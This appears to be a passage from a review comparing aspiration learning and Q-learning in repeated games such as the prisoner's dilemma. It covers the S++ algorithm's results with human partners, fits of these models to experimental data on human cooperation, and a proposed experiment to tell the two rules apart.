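In the running prisoner's dilemma, for example, one efficient plan alternates between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only player 1 defects. This plan gives player 1 an average payoff of 3.5 and player 2 an average of 1.5. If player 1's aspiration is 3.3, player 1 can consider this plan but not cooperation in every round. If player 2 refuses the plan, player 1's aspiration falls, and once it is below 3, player 1 can consider cooperation in every round. In simulations of chicken, two S++ players likewise tried to exploit each other at first and then switched to fair strategies.

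Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in two-player games where each player had two actions, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst result and success in evolving populations. S++ had an average rank of 1.2, M-Qubed 13.2 and Q-learning 14.4. The shorter games put slow learners at a disadvantage. By average payoff across partners, M-Qubed rose from 20th after 1,000 rounds to 4th after 50,000, and Q-learning from 17th to 7th. S++ also had an advantage because it had access to its partner's payoffs.

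The study compares aspirations with value estimates more closely, because some of the other algorithms chose from the same set of strategies. EEE mostly follows the strategy with the best average payoff so far and sometimes explores, like an ε-greedy Q-learner. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

| How the player chooses | Full set of strategies | Simpler set |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
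| EEE | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Aspiration learning did better with either set. Crandall and colleagues attribute this partly to loyalty, since S++ rarely abandoned mutual cooperation once established. Exploration sometimes disrupts a good arrangement, and a satisfied player has no reason to explore. But S++ also calculates in advance the payoff each strategy could yield, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aspiration rule.

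### S++ with human partners

S++ was much less successful with people. In a first experiment, participants played four games of at least 50 rounds each. People paired with S++ reached the mutually cooperative outcome, defined as the Nash bargaining solution, in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either, so the low rate wasn't due to the algorithm alone.

Crandall and colleagues then let players exchange messages before each round. They extended S++ into S#, which announces its plans, threatens punishment and considers its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner who repeatedly breaks them.

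In the final experiment, 66 people played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the alternator game without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S++ cooperated about as often without messages as these pairs did with messages.

Many participants abandoned established cooperation, which nearly always reduced their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke promises they had made in messages. The researchers estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, with everything else unchanged, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# players.

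## Evidence on how people learn

How well a learning rule performs does not show how accurately it describes people's behavior. Researchers test whether people use aspiration learning or Q-learning by comparing each rule's predictions with choices made in experiments. People paired with the algorithm S++, for example, often abandoned cooperation that was giving them high payoffs, which a satisfied aspiration learner would not do.

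### Cooperating when others do

In group experiments, people tend to cooperate more after others in their group have cooperated, which researchers call conditional cooperation. In its "moody" form, people do this only if they themselves cooperated in the last round. After defecting, they are about equally likely to cooperate whatever the others did, or slightly less likely if many cooperated.

Ezaki and colleagues showed that aspiration learners can produce both patterns without knowing what anyone else did. In their simulations, 100 Bush–Mosteller learners each play the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, choosing one action for all four. The payoffs are those of the running game, except that a lone defector gets 5. Each player has a constant aspiration and learns only from its own action and its average payoff.

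The table shows the new probability of cooperating for a player who had an aspiration of 0.5 and had been equally likely to cooperate or defect. The values are for one of the paper's settings, before allowing for mistakes.

| Neighbours who cooperated | If the player cooperated | If the player defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 3% |

A cooperator gets more when more neighbours cooperate, so its next choice depends on what they did even though it never sees their choices. A defector gets at least 1, which always satisfies it, so it becomes more likely to defect again. Most players who have just defected are already unlikely to cooperate, so their probability of cooperating can't fall much further and varies little with what their neighbours did.

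In the simulations, both patterns appeared when aspirations were between 0 and 1 and players reacted strongly enough to their payoffs. At an aspiration of 2, which helps two players cooperate, the results contradicted the experiments because players whose neighbours had all defected were more likely to cooperate if they had defected themselves. If the model is right, people's aspirations are low enough that mutual defection satisfies them. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that such low aspirations protect people from those who always defect, whereas a Pavlov player would cooperate with a constant defector every other round.

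Ezaki and colleagues' model matched human data only qualitatively. They checked whether cooperation rose or fell in the same way as in published experiments, but did not fit the model to individual choices. In one of those experiments, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), 25–45% of participants almost always cooperated or almost always defected. These habits alone would make people who had just cooperated more likely to cooperate again, so part of the moody pattern may involve no learning.

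Horita, Takezawa and colleagues then fitted the model to new data in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017). They had 200 Japanese students play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half the students kept the same partners throughout each game, while the others got new partners every round. All could see what their current group members had done and earned in the previous round.

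The researchers compared the aspiration model with a rule for moody conditional cooperation and with the Roth–Erev model. A Roth–Erev learner keeps a score for each action, based on the payoffs from using it, and favours actions with higher scores. It closely resembles a memoryless Q-learner, but it updates every action's score in every round. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

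| Game | Partners | Moody rule | Aspiration model | Roth–Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Same | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | New | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods | Same | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods | New | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The two learning models did better than the moody rule in three of the four cases, even though they don't use the other players' actions. Neither model was consistently better than the other. They were almost tied in the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, which is closest to the games discussed so far.

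The fitted aspirations were also lower than the smallest possible payoff, so every outcome satisfied the model's players, and a higher payoff just reinforced the last action more strongly. Because the aspiration level did not separate good outcomes from bad ones, the model's good fit is not evidence that people have a target. The low aspirations also conflict with Ezaki and colleagues' explanation, which requires a cooperator to be disappointed when everyone else defects.

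### Duopolies in the laboratory

Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006), in *Learning to collude*, tested the idea that firms collude when they aspire to the average profit in the economy. They ran ten sessions, each with nine or ten students. On every "day" of a session, each student chose one of six trading strategies and used it against all the others in turn. The strategies included copying the rival's output and producing the same amount whatever the rival did. At the end of each day, students learned their own profit and the average. In some sessions, they could also pay to see another student's strategy and profit.

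A student would earn 648 per day if everyone colluded and 576 in the ordinary competitive equilibrium. Dixon and colleagues classified six of the ten sessions as collusive at the end, two as competitive and two as intermediate. One of the six collusive sessions had a final average of 625, below the paper's cutoff of 630. Another used the same students as an earlier session, so the ten results are not independent.

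Collusion is weak evidence for aspirations here because it was also a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else copies their rivals, no strategy earns more than copying. The researchers also simulated a population in which profitable strategies spread and no one had an aspiration, and over 80% of the population ended up copying. The design also differs from the setting of Dixon's earlier theorem, in which the same two firms always face each other.

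Dixon and colleagues looked for aspirations more directly by examining 17 students in two sessions. For each student, they counted the days when profit had risen but was still below average, which should dissatisfy an aspiration learner, and the days when profit had fallen but was still above average, which should dissatisfy a student who judged by past profit. They divided each count by the student's number of strategy changes. The first ratio was larger for 11 students according to the paper's text, or 12 according to its tables, and they concluded that aspiration rules were more common.

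This conclusion doesn't follow from the ratios. Some are greater than 1, so the counts must include days after which the student did not change strategy. Since both ratios have the same denominator, comparing them shows only which situation occurred more often, not which one led students to switch. The first ratio was larger than the second for seven of the eight students examined in a competitive session, but for only five of nine in a collusive one. As the researchers acknowledge, the results do not support the prediction that aspiration learners are the ones who collude.

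### Adjusting to an unseen change

In the experiment in *Learning to Respond* (Shor, 2001), each participant acted as a monopolist without knowing it. Participants moved a slider between 0 and 100 and saw a new payoff every second for ten minutes. They didn't know how the slider affected the payoff, whether anyone else was playing, or when the payoffs might change. The best position was 40 at first and 60 after an unannounced shift in demand.

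For 56 participants, the shift immediately raised the payoff at 40 from 60 to about 88. For another 22, the payoff at 40 stayed the same, so they could discover the shift only by trying positions above 45. The typical participant in the first group found the new best position within 100 seconds, and those in the second group took only slightly longer.

Shor compared several learning models after dividing the slider into ten ranges. The satisficing model follows Karandikar and colleagues' rule, including the trembles. In a second aspiration model, a player whose payoff exceeds the aspiration becomes more likely, but not certain, to repeat the action. In the Roth–Erev models, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to its accumulated payoffs.

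The table gives each model's average squared error, where lower is better. Shor chose the settings that best fitted the whole first group and then used them to predict the second group's choices.

| Model | First group, before shift | First group, after shift | Second group, before shift | Second group, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Second aspiration model | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
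| Roth–Erev, basic | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Roth–Erev, with forgetting and experiments | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Random choice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The satisficing model had the lowest overall error in both groups. In the first group, its advantage came from the period before the shift. Afterwards, the second aspiration model and the fuller Roth–Erev model did better. In the second group, the satisficing model made the most accurate predictions after the shift, which is the best evidence that satisficing describes fast adjustment.

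The basic Roth–Erev model adjusts slowly because it never discounts old payoffs. If two actions have accumulated payoffs of 400 and 100, a few good results from the second will hardly change the player's choices. A version that discards its records when payoffs change did much better after the shift. The models did not include Q-learning, and a Q-learner with a constant α also discounts old payoffs, so these results count against long memory more than against value estimates.

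The way people experimented gives some support to aspiration learning. They tended to search through many positions and then settle again, as an aspiration learner does after an upward tremble, instead of making isolated random deviations like an ε-greedy Q-learner. Participants also said in informal interviews that they had learned what a good payoff was and tried to maintain it, but these remarks helped Shor choose which models to test. Each participant was also alone, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a partner who is also learning.

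### Q-learners and people in the prisoner's dilemma

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) asked whether Q-learners and people cooperate under the same conditions. The Q-learners remembered both players' last actions and never stopped exploring. Their learning rate α and exploration rate ε were between 0.01 and 0.1. Schaefer simulated 100 pairs for a million rounds in each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, and counted a pair as cooperative if its learned strategies led it out of mutual defection and did not leave either player exploited more than half the time.

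The human data came from laboratory experiments with 24 combinations of payoffs and chances of another round. For each combination, Schaefer compared the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game with the average for the 100 most similar simulated cases. Similarity depended on two measures of how strongly the game's payoffs and expected length favour cooperation. The correlation between the human and simulated figures was above 0.8.

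This shows that Q-learners and people respond to similar incentives, but not that they learn in the same way. The people had played only six earlier games, while the Q-learners had a million rounds to learn.

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) analysed 232,298 choices from such experiments. The table compares these choices with Pavlov, one of the main strategies that Schaefer's cooperative Q-learners adopted.

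| Last round | Share of people who cooperated next | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 97% | Cooperates |
| Only the other player defected | 31% | Defects |
| Only the player defected | 33% | Defects |
| Both defected | 5% | Cooperates |

The largest difference is after mutual defection, when Pavlov always cooperates and people hardly ever do. Q-learners and people therefore cooperate in similar games but use different strategies. The basic aspiration rule also fits these data poorly. Under that rule, someone who has just exploited a cooperator should defect again, because they received the highest payoff in the game, but a third of people switched. A Bush–Mosteller learner could switch too, because it doesn't always repeat an action that gave a satisfying payoff.

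A high correlation is also unsurprising because cooperation depends strongly on the game's incentives. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested how well different models predict average cooperation in sessions not used to fit them. A regression on a single measure of the incentives reduced the squared error by 63% compared with always guessing the average.

Their own learning model reduced it by 73%, slightly more than the best machine-learning method. In this model, people learn only how to begin a new game, and a higher total payoff in one game makes them more likely to begin the next in the same way. In one example, five rounds of mutual cooperation raise a person's chance of starting with cooperation from 43% to 66%. The model has neither an aspiration level nor an average value for each action. It supports the idea that people learn from payoffs, but it doesn't favour either aspiration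 learning or Q-learning.

### Why choices reveal so little about the rule

The two rules can produce the same choices. Suppose that in each round one of two options pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the player sees both results. A player who updates both value estimates with α = 1 remembers only the last round. Without exploration, it switches only when its last choice paid 0. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) describes how a value-learning model becomes win-stay, lose-shift in this way.

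Q-learning and aspiration learning can also produce the same choices in the running prisoner's dilemma, where players see only their own payoffs. If a memoryless Q-learner with α = 0.9, γ = 0 and estimates of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection meets a single defection while cooperating, its estimate for cooperation drops to 0.3. It then defects, and unless it explores, it keeps defecting because the payoff is always at least 1. An aspiration learner with a constant aspiration of 0.5 that reacts strongly to every disappointment makes the same choices. A Q-learner with memory can also learn Pavlov, and its choices then match those of an aspiration learner with a higher aspiration.

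Researchers can't observe a person's aspiration, so they have to estimate it or assume a value. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* (2026) fitted win-stay, lose-shift and four value-learning models to the same participants. It counted any payoff above zero as a win, which amounts to a constant aspiration of zero. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* counted a payoff as a win if it was at least as high as the previous one, which amounts to an aspiration with β = 1. If someone gets 3 and then 1, the payoff of 1 is a win under the first definition and a loss under the second. A poor fit may therefore mean that the researchers assumed the wrong aspiration rather than that people have none.

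Simulating fitted models can reveal differences that a comparison of fit misses. In *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* (2023), win-stay, lose-shift and a value-learning model fitted the bats' choices about equally well. But simulated win-stay, lose-shift players succeeded 52% of the time in both stable and frequently changing conditions, while the real bats succeeded 61% of the time in stable conditions and 44% in changing ones.

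Another test is whether payoffs before the most recent one affect the next choice, as they usually do for a Q-learner but not under strict win-stay, lose-shift. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* (2016) found that rats were more likely to return to a feeder after two wins there in a row than after a win in general. This is evidence against the strict rule but not against Bush–Mosteller learning, in which choice probabilities also depend on earlier payoffs.

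### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would change people's aspirations while keeping the values of their available actions the same. Participants could practise with three buttons that always pay 8, 4 and 2 until they had learned the payoffs. The experimenter would then remove the button that pays 8. A comparison group would practise with buttons that always pay 4, 4 and 2, and the experimenter would then remove one of the buttons that pay 4.

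A Q-learner would behave the same in both groups. Apart from occasional exploration, it would choose the remaining button that pays 4, because the value of a missing button doesn't affect its choice between the other two. An aspiration learner used to 8 would keep switching between the remaining buttons, because both pay less than its aspiration level. At β = 0.05, this would last at least about 30 rounds. In the comparison group, once an aspiration learner tried the button that pays 4, it would keep choosing it.

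The first choice after the removal would provide a further test. A Q-learner would nearly always choose the button that pays 4, while an aspiration learner would be equally likely to choose either button because it doesn't remember what each action paid. People might also combine the rules, trying another button when disappointed and using remembered payoffs to choose which one. In that case, both groups would choose the better button first, but the group used to 8 would leave it more often.
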